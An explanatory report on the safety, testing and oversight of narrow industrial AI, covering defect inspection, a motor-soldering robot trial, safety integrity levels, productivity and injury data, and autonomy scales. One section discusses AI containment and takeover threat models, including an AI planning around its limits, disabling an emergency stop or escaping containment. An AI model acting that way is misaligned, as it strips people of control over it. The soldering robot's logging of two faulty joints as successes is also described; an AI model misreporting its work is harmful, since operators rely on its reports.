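# Deploying AI of less than human ability in factories and transport: safety, containment, testing and oversight

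## What sub-human-level AI is and how industrial safety is measured

Sub-human-level AI is artificial intelligence that is less capable overall than a competent person, though it may be faster or more accurate than people at one narrow task. Factories use such systems to find defects and guide robot arms, process plants use them to advise on temperatures and flows, and some vehicles use them to drive. Their outputs can control heavy, hot or fast-moving equipment, so a mistake may injure someone as well as spoil a product. Engineers developed methods for keeping dangerous machinery safe long before factories used machine learning, and most of those methods assume that a person wrote the controller's rules and can read them, which is not true of learned systems. How far learned systems can be both safe and useful depends on the task, the conditions and the protection around them.

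The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before and over twice the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, including 354,000 (59%) in China, almost 38,500 in the United States and 36,219 in Japan. The federation, an industry association, forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its count includes both arms that repeat one programmed weld and arms guided by a camera and a neural network, so at most 5 million industrial robots were AI-guided in 2025. The count also excludes inspection cameras, process controllers and vehicles that run AI. The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* describes robots that use AI to work independently as increasingly common.

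### Which systems the label covers

The label "sub-human-level" describes a deployed system in its job, not AI in general, since the strongest general models of 2026 exceed people on many tests. Most AI in industrial plants is small and specialised. *IFR releases position paper on AI in robotics* (Process Online, 2026) reports that defect detection is a common use of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled.

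*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised system that learns without labelled defects and inspects strips of five plastic vials on a pharmaceutical line. The team photographed 782 good strips repeatedly, cut the photographs into 2.8 million small grey patches, and trained a network to reproduce them. Because the network was trained only on good vials, it reproduces flaws badly, so the system scores each patch by how much the reproduction differs from the photograph. If any patch's score passes a threshold, the machine rejects the product. The inspection has to finish within half a second. The network counts as sub-human however many flaws it finds, because it can do nothing else, while a person at the same station could also notice a leaking pipe or a jammed gripper.

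An AI system of less than human ability overall can still outperform people at the one job it does. Research going back to the 1970s puts typical human error on complex inspection tasks at 20% to 30%. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) reports that most of its model's apparent false alarms were real but faint defects that inspectors had passed as good. The developers made that judgment while reviewing their own model's errors, so it deserves some caution. The model also missed 6 of 96 defective samples.

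A factory experiment gives firmer numbers. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked workers at a Siemens plant to judge 200 images of electronic products each, 9,600 judgments in all. Every worker saw a quality score from the AI. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the suspected fault lay. The team measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on good products and the success rate on defective ones:

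- the AI alone reached 95.6%;
- workers with only the score reached 88.6%;
- workers with the score and the heatmap reached 96.3%.

Workers who saw only a number from the AI did worse than the AI alone, while most of those who could also see its reasons did slightly better than it. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment did not measure how well inspectors do unaided.

By contrast, a robot model that follows spoken instructions can have a far wider range than any inspection network, but it does each job less well than a trained worker. It may manage to put a bracket in the blue bin when asked, and if asked to clear the bench, it will probably try that too. It is also harder to test, because a plant can list the defects an inspection network must find but can hardly list everything somebody might ask a robot to do. Both kinds of system fall under the definition, and limited ability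 alone doesn't make either safe, because a robot arm can hit just as hard when a poor model controls it.

### Learned and programmed control

A programmed controller follows rules that an engineer wrote, so anyone who doubts a rule can find it in the code and change it. With a learned controller, the engineer chooses the general form of a model, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the training examples. Those parameters hold the controller's information about its task.

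According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, engineers can often check the code that runs a model much as they check other software. They can also check parameters that are simple enough to read, such as the coefficients of a linear formula. But the parameters of a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand or verify, so assessors need other evidence.

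AI also changes how engineers repair faults. In *Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, Belliardi (2026), secretary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) committee for industrial automation, gave his personal view that engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident, and that a fix may mean retraining the model where a programmer would once have patched a single component. As the Bureau of Indian Standards text points out, many models are deterministic and only seem random because their surroundings are too complex for anyone to foresee every input. Belliardi's description of learned systems as probabilistic, with outputs that can change even when the inputs do not, is therefore too sweeping for much plant AI.

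Real installations mix learned and programmed parts. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection cell at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. A learned detector picks out each cooker hood on the conveyor, and a programmed rule starts the inspection once a hood has stood still in the right zone for more than three seconds. Single networks often apply one standard to a whole component even where different regions need different thresholds, a problem that *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) identifies in earlier inspection systems. Written rules can also make up for this weakness.

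Learned components are especially vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a camera system trained on dry metal parts has to inspect parts covered in a film of oil. Some reflections from the oil look like scratches, and others hide real scratches. The model still returns answers, but more of them are wrong, even though the software hasn't changed.

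At Silverline, overhead lamps cast reflections and shadows on metal and glass, which made the defect detector less accurate. The team added and moved lights, fitted an anti-glare lens and retrained the model on images taken under the new lighting. The detector then reached about 85% accuracy. Most of its remaining errors were false alarms on white hoods, where it mistook the backlit button icons for flaws.

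In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a classifier of surface defects scored 99.26% on ordinary test images, 87.78% on mildly degraded images, and below 40% on more strongly degraded ones. The researchers degraded the images artificially, so these figures measure the model's sensitivity to degradation but give little indication of how often a plant would encounter such images. Their system sends a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below 0.90 or when its two leading answers are close. This helps only if confidence falls along with accuracy, and the researchers list calibration, the matching of stated confidence to actual accuracy, as remaining work.

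A change in the plant can also make a model wrong even though its inputs look the same, which is usually called concept drift. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator can safely come to a machine. If the plant later runs the machine faster, the same distance reading calls for a different answer. Checking the sensor readings alone would not detect this.

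### The vocabulary of safety in one robot cell

The Silverline cell can also illustrate the basic terms of industrial safety. Its robot arm carries a camera and lamps around each hood while an operator works nearby. The definitions come mainly from IEC 61508, the general international standard for automatic protection systems.

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In this case the hazard is the moving arm, and the event to prevent is the arm striking the operator. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Slowing the arm lowers both, because the operator has more time to step back and any blow is weaker. Safety here means freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe machine can still carry some risk.

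A safety function is an automatic action that brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specific hazard arises. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, follows the process-industry standard IEC 61511 in defining the safe state as the state of the process when safety is achieved. At Silverline, this means the arm is at a standstill. The safe-speed monitoring and emergency-stop logic there run on an industrial controller separate from the server that runs the AI. Functional safety, in the short definition that Belliardi quotes, is the part of safety that depends on such systems responding correctly to their inputs. It includes a speed monitor, which protects people only if it works when needed, but not a fixed fence, which does not respond to inputs.

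Operating conditions are the stated conditions under which a system may run. For this cell, they would include the hood models, the speed limits, the marked zones for people and the robot, the operators' training, and the lighting, which is easy to overlook. If a maintenance crew changed the type of lamp, the cell would keep running, but the 85% figure would no longer apply.

The defect detector has no part in the emergency stop. The immediate result of an error is a needless check or a missed flaw. Ünal and colleagues accepted 85% accuracy for the pilot because the operator looks at every region that the detector flags. This guards well against false alarms but does little to catch misses, especially as operators looked at the product 82% less often once the cell was running. The AI can still affect how the arm moves, and the team listed unexpected robot behaviour after an unfamiliar input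 among its safety risks. The emergency stop halts the arm regardless of which command started the movement.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 defines four levels of required reliability for safety functions, called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability that it fails when called on. For a function that acts more often, or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table converts that rate into years of continuous running.

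| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

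If a reactor overheats once in ten years and its automatic shutdown has a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, overheating goes unchecked 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. The hourly failure rate is the right measure for a robot cell, where people may come near the arm many times a shift. The long intervals are averages for a single machine, and failures are more frequent across a large number of machines. A thousand machines running around the clock, each with a safety function that fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, would together have nearly one dangerous failure a year on average.

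A SIL applies to a safety function, and a robot or AI model does not have one merely because it is accurate. The classifier in *RobustDefect-LLM* gets about one in 135 ordinary test images wrong. At one product a minute, roughly the pace of the Silverline cell, it would make an error about every two and a quarter hours. Even SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, a rate more than 40,000 times lower. The comparison is rough because few misjudged scratches are dangerous.

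A low failure rate is not enough to qualify equipment for a SIL. The standard also sets requirements for redundancy and for the quality of the design process, because equipment can fail randomly, as when a relay wears out, or systematically, as when a design error produces the same failure whenever the same cause returns. The mistakes of a trained network are mostly like design errors. If glare causes a detector to make a mistake today, the same glare will cause it tomorrow, and an identical network installed as a backup would fail on the same image.

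IEC 61508 has not yet been updated for learned software. Its second edition dates from 2010. A draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), went out for a vote in February 2025 and adds definitions for classes of AI software. In May 2026, Belliardi still listed the new edition as in progress.

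## Judging whether a factory task is worth giving to AI

When a factory considers AI for a job, a person usually does that job already. Sometimes conventional automation could do it too, meaning a robot that repeats a fixed series of positions an engineer has taught it. The AI system has to be better than both for the station as a whole, and accuracy on test images is only a small part of that comparison. The factory also needs to know how many good and faulty products leave the station in an hour, what happens after an error, how much staff time the machine still needs, and how often people get hurt.

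Improving one of these often makes another worse. A robot that stops whenever somebody comes near will hurt fewer people but make fewer products. A robot that checks its own work saves an operator's time, but if it records a failed step as a success, a faulty product moves down the line. A 2026 factory trial measured most of these together, but for only a little over five hours.

### The motor-soldering trial

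In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a robot cell that solders power cables to electric motors in Pohang, South Korea. They all work for Neuromeka, which makes the robot and runs the factory, so the company was testing its own product.

Each motor needs three cables: one red, one black and one white. The robot picks a motor off a table, sets it in a holder, pushes the tip of each cable through a hole in a circuit board and solders it. Other machines on the line already wound the coils and welded the stators, but workers had still done this step by hand. The motors arrive in random positions, the cables bend, and the gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm, so a robot replaying fixed positions would often miss.

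The team kept scripted control for movements that are the same every time and used learning for the rest.

| Job | Type of control | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the steps and making fixed movements | Scripted | None |
| Lining the gripper up with a motor | Learned | 8 min 11 s |
| Finding the holes in the camera image | Learned | 9 min 7 s |
| Inserting a cable | Learned from human demonstrations | 19 min 34 s |
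| Bringing the soldering iron to the joint | Learned from human demonstrations | 3 min 57 s |
| Freeing a stuck cable | Scripted, triggered by a force sensor | None |
| Slowing or stopping for people | Learned detection, scripted speed limits | Simulation and under 8 min of real scans |

To pick up a motor, the robot takes a picture, estimates how far its gripper is from the right position, and moves. It repeats this until the remaining correction is under half a centimetre and half a degree, and then a scripted movement lowers and closes the gripper. To insert a cable, a network copies movements that people made while steering the arm with a hand controller. The same network estimates whether the cable is fully in, and the scheduler moves to the next step when that estimate passes 0.95.

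The recordings for the four learned task components add up to about 41 minutes, which is very little for a learned robot controller. But development took a year. The team tried and dropped a general-purpose grasping program, plain imitation from whole camera images, and reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error. While learning this way, the robot repeatedly damaged soldering-iron and cable tips. A plant planning a similar project would probably spend most of its budget on engineers.

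### Output and defects

The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes. Kim and colleagues report that it averaged 159 seconds per motor, against 141 seconds for three experienced workers timed 37 times in total. The robot's average leaves out the time it spent slowed or stopped because somebody was near. Dividing the 5 hours 10 minutes by 108 gives 172 seconds per motor, 22% longer than the workers took, and that total still leaves out three stoppages.

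On the other hand, people take breaks. Kim and colleagues assume 10 minutes' rest after every 50 minutes' work, to satisfy Korean law. Using the 159-second figure, they project that the robot's total output passes a worker's after about an hour. The workers' 141 seconds also leaves out walking and switching between tasks, which bring the time to about 163 seconds. The table applies each figure to an eight-hour shift, with breaks for the workers and no stoppages for the robot.

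| Basis | Seconds per motor | Motors in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, soldering only | 141 | 170 |
| Worker, with walking and task changes | 163 | 147 |
| Robot, without pauses for people | 159 | 181 |
| Robot, with pauses for people | 172 | 167 |

Counting the interruptions on both sides puts the robot about 13% ahead. Counting only the robot's interruptions puts it slightly behind.

The larger gain should come from what the operator does instead of soldering. Before the trial, one person ran a dipping machine, soldered the cables and tested the finished motors, one job after another, at about 319 seconds per motor. With the robot soldering, the three jobs can run at the same time. Kim and colleagues calculate that this stage would then take 160 to 176 seconds per motor, raising its output by 81% to 99%. But the whole process takes about 3,197 seconds of work per motor, and they put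 the overall gain at only about 5%. If the other stages also run at the same time, speeding up this one raises the factory's output only if it was the slowest.

Two of the 324 insert-and-solder operations failed, a success rate of 99.4%. Kim and colleagues' abstract gives this figure as the pass rate on product-level quality tests, but the paper calculates it from operations. A motor needs all three of its joints, and the two failures were probably in different motors, since photographs show a black cable at both failed joints and each motor has only one black cable. In that case, 106 of the 108 motors, or 98.1%, would have been right first time.

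The gap between the success rate per operation and the success rate per product widens with the number of operations. If each operation succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, a product that needs *n* operations is right with probability *pⁿ*. For three joints at 99.4% each, that is about 98.2%. A product with twenty such joints would need repair about 11% of the time. A supplier's success rate per operation can therefore look excellent even when the plant would find the number of faulty products unacceptable.

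Two failures are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and the paper gives no failure rate for workers at the same station, so the trial can't establish whether the robot makes fewer bad joints than people do. The team did compare how the joints looked. Fifty people each chose the two best-looking of six motors, without knowing which ones the robot had soldered. The robot's two motors got 78 of the 100 choices, compared with about 33 expected by chance. The preference is clear, but it may not hold for the other 106 motors the robot soldered, because only two were in the test. The factory's normal tests are more relevant to whether a motor will last. Inspectors hang 2.5 kg from the soldered cables for a minute and measure the electrical resistance between them.

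### Recovery from errors and the operator's time

Besides the two failed joints, the robot had several problems that the defect figures do not include. The counts below are calculated from the rates Kim and colleagues report.

| Problem | Times | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cable not inserted within the time limit | 3 | The robot discarded the cable and tried another |
| Cable only partly inserted, but recorded as done | 2 | An operator found the fault at inspection and repaired it in about 47 s |
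| Operator forgot to load cables | 2 | The run stopped until the operator loaded them |
| Solder jammed in the feeder | 1 | The run stopped for repairs, about 310 s |

The robot dealt with three of the eight problems alone. The two bad joints are the most troubling, because the robot recorded both as successes. Each time, the cable tip caught on the edge of the hole, bent, and then snapped in and vibrated. The cable was fully inserted for a moment, so the network's estimate passed the threshold and the scheduler moved on, but the cable then settled back partway out. The plant loses a little time when a robot detects a failed step, but depends on somebody noticing when the robot doesn't detect it.

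After the run, the team made the robot confirm each insertion for half a second and added checks for seven other problems. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, most of these checks detected 97% to 100% of cases, but the check for failed solder joints detected only 78%, so people still have to inspect the motors. In the trial, an operator came every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take away finished motors. The robot completes four or five motors in that time, so a fault that affected every motor could spoil about five before anyone saw it.

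The operator may also have little time to spare. Dipping and testing took 156 seconds per motor before the trial. If those steps still need the operator throughout, a 172-second cycle leaves about 16 seconds per motor for all other work, including loading, unloading and repairs. Buying a second robot for the same operator would probably not double the output.

The cell has no fence, and its output depends on how it protects people. A laser scanner feeds a network that estimates whether anything has entered the space around the arms. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed when somebody is close to the table and stops when somebody reaches into the working area. Kim and colleagues replayed recordings from the production of 10 motors and estimated that this adds 9% to production time. A simpler rule, which stops the robot whenever the scanner detects anything within 20 cm of the table, added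 23%.

The productivity gain at this station depends on the monitor, which Kim and colleagues describe as a research prototype with no safety certification. A plant that had to use the simpler rule would need about 196 seconds per motor and make 147 motors in a shift, the same number a worker makes when walking and task changes are included.

The team also calculated how hard the arm could hit somebody at the reduced speed. The worst case, 0.295 joules, is below the limits they used for the hand, arm and chest, but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They judged a blow to the face unlikely because the arm works between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, but someone bending down to look at a joint could bring their face into that range. Slowing the arm to about 43% of normal speed would meet the face limit, but the work would take more time.

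### Comparison with other kinds of robot control

Kim and colleagues also tested other controllers on the same hardware, with 150 attempts at each step. Their own controller succeeded more than 99% of the time on every step. Conventional methods, which find the cable and hole in the image and calculate a movement from them, did worse, partly because the circuit board reflects light. But these methods had to use the cell's inexpensive cameras. The team acknowledges that factories commonly use precise industrial 3D cameras to pick up parts like these motors, and that such a camera might have solved some of the problem, at a higher price. A plant should get a quote for the better camera before deciding it needs a learned controller.

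The test also included π0.5, a general robot model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. After further training on the same small set of recordings, it was worse at inserting cables than the conventional methods. It could reach and grasp a motor, but often at the wrong angle, which made the next step harder. More training data might have narrowed the gap, but the test was meant to show what each method could do with the amount a factory can easily collect.

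π0.5 is a robotic foundation model, meaning a model with broad training that engineers can adapt to many tasks and types of robot. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed how ready such models are for factories. They drew up 149 criteria from the literature on industrial robots, covering matters such as safety, response time, perception and the cost of fitting a model into an existing plant. They then checked 324 models against every criterion, 48,276 decisions in all. A language model helped with the scoring, and the team compared its judgments with those of experts.

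Kube and colleagues conclude that industrial maturity is "limited and uneven". Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and tended to do well in one or two areas and poorly elsewhere. Two of the three researchers work for Siemens, which sells factory automation, so they know what plants ask for but also have a commercial interest in the findings. They rated each model from the literature and did not run it in a plant, so a manager can't use a low score to estimate how often a model would drop a part. A single task also requires a model to meet only some of the 149 criteria.

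The Neuromeka cell wouldn't qualify for the survey, because each of its controllers does one narrow job. This narrowness helped because engineers could test each learned step separately, and the scripted parts needed no training data. For a plant that makes the same motor all year, a narrow system currently looks like the better choice. A foundation model would be more attractive to a workshop that makes something different every week, because collecting new demonstrations for each product would take too long. But such a workshop also has the least chance to test the robot before the job changes.

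### Productivity across US manufacturing

A trial at one station can't show what usually happens to a company that adopts AI. The best evidence on that comes from the US Census Bureau. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a compulsory survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants that 22.8% used AI in any form in 2021. An earlier paper on the same survey, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that 43% of plant managers named cost as a barrier to using AI, 28% could see no use for it, and only 12% mentioned a lack of expertise.

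A newer figure comes from *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), a trade-press article on an analysis of a different Census survey by the software company Digit Software. It reports that 87% of US manufacturing facilities still did not use AI. This doesn't show that adoption has fallen from the higher 2021 figure, because the two surveys define and count AI use differently.

The 2025 paper also estimates what AI did to productivity. Its main measure is total factor productivity, which compares a plant's output with all the labour, equipment and other inputs it uses. The team scored each plant on how widely it used AI and then estimated the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in that score. They used three methods:

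- Comparing plants in 2021, after adjusting for size, industry, management, equipment and other technology, they found productivity 1.3% lower where AI use was higher.
- Following about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017, they found that firms that took up more AI lost about 2% in value added, relative to other firms.
- Using an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect productivity only through AI use, they estimated a loss of 44%.

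The team's instrumental variable was whether a manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers hadn't named it used more AI. The 44% estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. The method also fails if the manager's answer reflects something else about the plant that affects productivity. Several checks for this were reassuring, but no check can rule it out. Losses of 1% to 2% are a more sensible starting point for most plants, though all three methods show that productivity fell at first.

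Firms that used more AI in 2017 had grown faster by 2021. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% in revenue and 0.3% in labour productivity. These figures leave out firms that went out of business, including any that failed partly because of AI, and the team says that the long-term results could be worse than they look.

Older plants that adopted AI lost the most productivity. They tended to give up established routines, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to dropping these routines. Plants that continuously produced a few products seemed to lose less. A plant considering AI should therefore plan for an initial drop in productivity and find out what its current workers notice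 and correct before taking them off the job.

These results cover scheduling, sales forecasting and logistics as well as inspection and robots, so they are not estimates for a robot cell. They also predate the generative AI tools that appeared from late 2022. But the disruption of adopting a new way of working depends less on how good the model is, and there is no obvious reason newer models would have removed it.

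### Injuries

Companies often justify robots on safety grounds, since a machine can take over lifting, cutting and work with chemicals. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues tested this in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), using injury records that US employers gave to the workplace safety regulator from 2005 to 2011. About 80,000 workplaces reported each year, mostly in dangerous industries. The team didn't know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots from the industries there and the number of robots in each industry.

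An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8). In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75 (1.02 to 2.48). These are rates per worker, so they don't fall just because a factory employs fewer people. But they can fall because the most dangerous jobs disappear, and the people who held those jobs may not have moved to safer ones. In the same US areas, deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5% and people reported more days of poor mental health. Gihleb and colleagues suggest that pressure on jobs caused this. They found no such harm to mental health in Germany, where growth in service jobs had largely made up for the jobs lost in manufacturing.

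In a summary on VoxDev, a development economics site, Luo and colleagues also report that the spread of industrial robots made workplaces in Chinese cities physically safer.

Results in warehouses have been more mixed. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied Amazon warehouses and counted severe and less severe injuries separately. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls, according to *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), an account from Greenwood's university, George Mason. SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that, across more than 140 warehouses, robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones. The article attributes the increase in minor injuries to faster work and more repetition at busy times.

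The total number of injuries can rise even when severe ones become rarer. If a warehouse had 10 severe and 50 minor injuries a year, the study's percentages would change these to 6 and about 89, raising the total from 60 to about 95. A single injury rate would show only the increase, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how one weighs four fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones, against about 39 more minor ones, such as strains and bruises.

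This also helps to explain why Amazon and its critics can both produce figures that support them. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* reports that the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. For 2022, Amazon reported 15% fewer recordable injuries at robotic sites than at its other sites, and 18% fewer that led to time off work, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety. Critics aren’t so sure* (2023). The two sides use different years and different definitions of injury. Neither comparison adjusts for differences in size, products or pace between the two kinds of site, which could matter more than the robots.

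None of these studies measures the effect of AI. Gihleb and colleagues counted all kinds of industrial robots, in years when such robots often could not detect a person nearby. The Amazon comparisons divide warehouses by whether they have robots, but do not separate robots that use learned software from those that follow programmed instructions. The findings are still relevant to an AI cell if it changes the physical work in a similar way, such as when a robot takes over the lifting and leaves a person to repeat one movement faster. At the motor factory, the operator who no longer solders may do more dipping and testing, so the plant should watch for strains from those tasks as well as injuries from being hit by the robot arm.

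A short trial can't show how dangerous a cell is. Even at a high rate of five injuries per 100 full-time jobs in a year, there is on average only one injury per 40,000 or so hours of work. The Neuromeka robot ran for just over five hours. A plant would have to run the cell for decades to see enough injuries to compare, so before production starts it has to examine the machine and the task to work out how somebody could get hurt.

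## How risk changes with capability, autonomy and scope

An AI system could hurt somebody by planning its way around the limits people have set for it, or by making a mistake. Much of the writing on AI safety concerns the first danger, which low ability reduces, because a system that can't understand its emergency stop can't plan to disable it. People who run factories have more reason to worry about mistakes. The harm a mistake does depends on the machine the AI controls, how much the AI does without a person checking, and how many different situations it has to handle.

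### Low capability as a protection

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) compares containing an AI to running a nuclear power station, where operators keep the chain reaction steady because they would have little chance of containing it once it ran away. Turchin suggests that AI also has a safe operating level, at which it is useful but can't break its containment from the inside. He puts this level at about the ability of 10 people working together, and expects an AI with the ability of more than 1,000 people to defeat most defences. He calls the lower figure an intuitive bet, based on how many people a boss usually manages in a small organisation, so it is too uncertain to design a plant around. But AI of less than human ability would be below the threshold even if the true figure were two people. Turchin considers his full set of defences "extremely redundant" for such systems,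 though he thinks some could be useful for home robots and self-driving cars.

He counts intelligence as only one source of danger, along with specific skills such as programming, access to money and human help, and general knowledge of the world. He thinks strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. An inspection network has almost none of these, but a general language model connected to a plant's computers may have some of each, even if it is a worse engineer than the people there. Giving the model internet access and passwords makes it more dangerous without making it more intelligent.

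*Safe AIs through engineering principles*, an undated forum post, proposes limiting AI with deliberate weak links, much as electricians fit fuses that blow at a lower current than the wiring can carry, and reactor designers make sure that even a meltdown can't bring together enough material for a nuclear explosion. A short program at the core of the system would score each possible action against goals chosen by people, pick the one with the highest or lowest score, and send it to the machine. Other AI systems could design some parts, but only to targets set by people. The post argues that such a program has no awareness or motivation, so it wouldn't try to escape.

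Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes limiting an AI system's task instead of its ability. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded job, and would restrict the information and resources that cross each service's boundary. He thinks a translation system, for example, could be safe even if it translated far better than any person. It could know a great deal about the world and still have no other job. This version of the argument is the most practical for a factory, because a plant can control a system's connections more easily than it can measure its intelligence.

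The argument is convincing for narrow systems. The vial-inspection network only scores images, and its training never rewarded it for influencing the inspectors or the reject mechanism. The argument is less convincing for a general model that can write programs and send messages, because the plant is then relying on an estimate of what the model can't do.

### What low capability doesn't prevent

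The usual objection to weak systems is that they aren't very useful. Someone replying to the forum post wrote that limited AI would be safer but "proportionately less useful", and that people need powerful AI to cure diseases and to stop others from releasing something dangerous. The author answered that limited systems could do the same work more slowly, and was told that slide rules could too, given enough time. The author thought this comparison unfair, since specialised AI can still make each engineer much more productive. Turchin finds a similar problem with containment, because an AI in very strict isolation could do little except solve abstract mathematical problems.

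This objection matters less in a factory, where most jobs are already bounded and a narrow system can do them well, as the motor-soldering cell did. But no factory can use strict isolation, because a robot controller has to move a robot to be useful.

Turchin distinguishes between AI that is "globally safe", meaning it couldn't take over the world if it tried, and AI that is "locally unsafe", meaning it can still make serious mistakes. He argues that an AI with an IQ of 100 would be globally safe even if people ran it a billion times, but it could still crash a car.

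A fuse protects the wiring by cutting off the current, whichever appliance caused the overload. The analogy fails because making a model less intelligent does not reduce the force of the motor it controls. The short program in the forum post would drive a forklift into somebody if a dirty camera lens made that route score highest. The equivalent of a fuse would be a separate device that limits the forklift's speed or cuts its power.

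Low ability can also cause accidents. A weak system is more likely to misread a scene or misjudge a weight, and it may not detect its own error, as when the soldering robot recorded two bad joints as successes. In Turchin's example, someone tells a home robot to remove every round object from a room, and it cuts off the person's head. The robot does this because it misunderstands the instruction, not because it is rebelling, and a more capable machine would probably have understood.

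Greater ability tends to make accidents less likely and deliberate evasion more likely. For the narrow systems in most factories, accidents are a much larger concern, so a more capable model usually makes the machine safer. That benefit can disappear if the plant then runs the machine faster or removes the safety fence. Turchin similarly thinks that containing an AI may encourage its owners to try more dangerous experiments.

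### Measuring autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person's approval or correction. Scope is the range of tasks, places, objects and conditions it is allowed to handle. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. An automatic emergency stop acts without anyone's approval, but it can only stop the machine. An assistant that answers questions about every machine in the plant has a wide scope but little autonomy, as long as a technician decides what to do with the answers.

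*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies the stages to three of the systems already described.

| Stage | Cooker-hood inspection | Vial inspection | Motor soldering |
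|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysis | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Decision | Operator | Automatic | Automatic |
| Action | Operator | Automatic | Automatic, except loading and repairs |

At the cooker-hood factory, the operator makes the final decision but relies on the detector to show where to look. Having a person make the final decision provides less control than it seems to if earlier stages determine what that person sees.

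The table also omits consequences. Vial inspection is automatic at every stage, like soldering, but its only physical action is to reject a strip of vials. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to look first at how automation changes people's work, including their workload and awareness of what is happening, and then at reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. A plant that uses only the four stages as a checklist will miss that second step.

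Human-factors researchers also disagree about how well such models predict what people do. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Their doubts are a good reason to observe operators at work before relying on a level of automation chosen from a model alone.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) sets out a better-known scale for road vehicles, with six levels defined by who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong.

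| Level | The system's job | The person's job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in stated conditions and can reach a safe stop alone | Can be a passenger |
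| 5 | Does all the driving, with no such limit on conditions | Can be a passenger |

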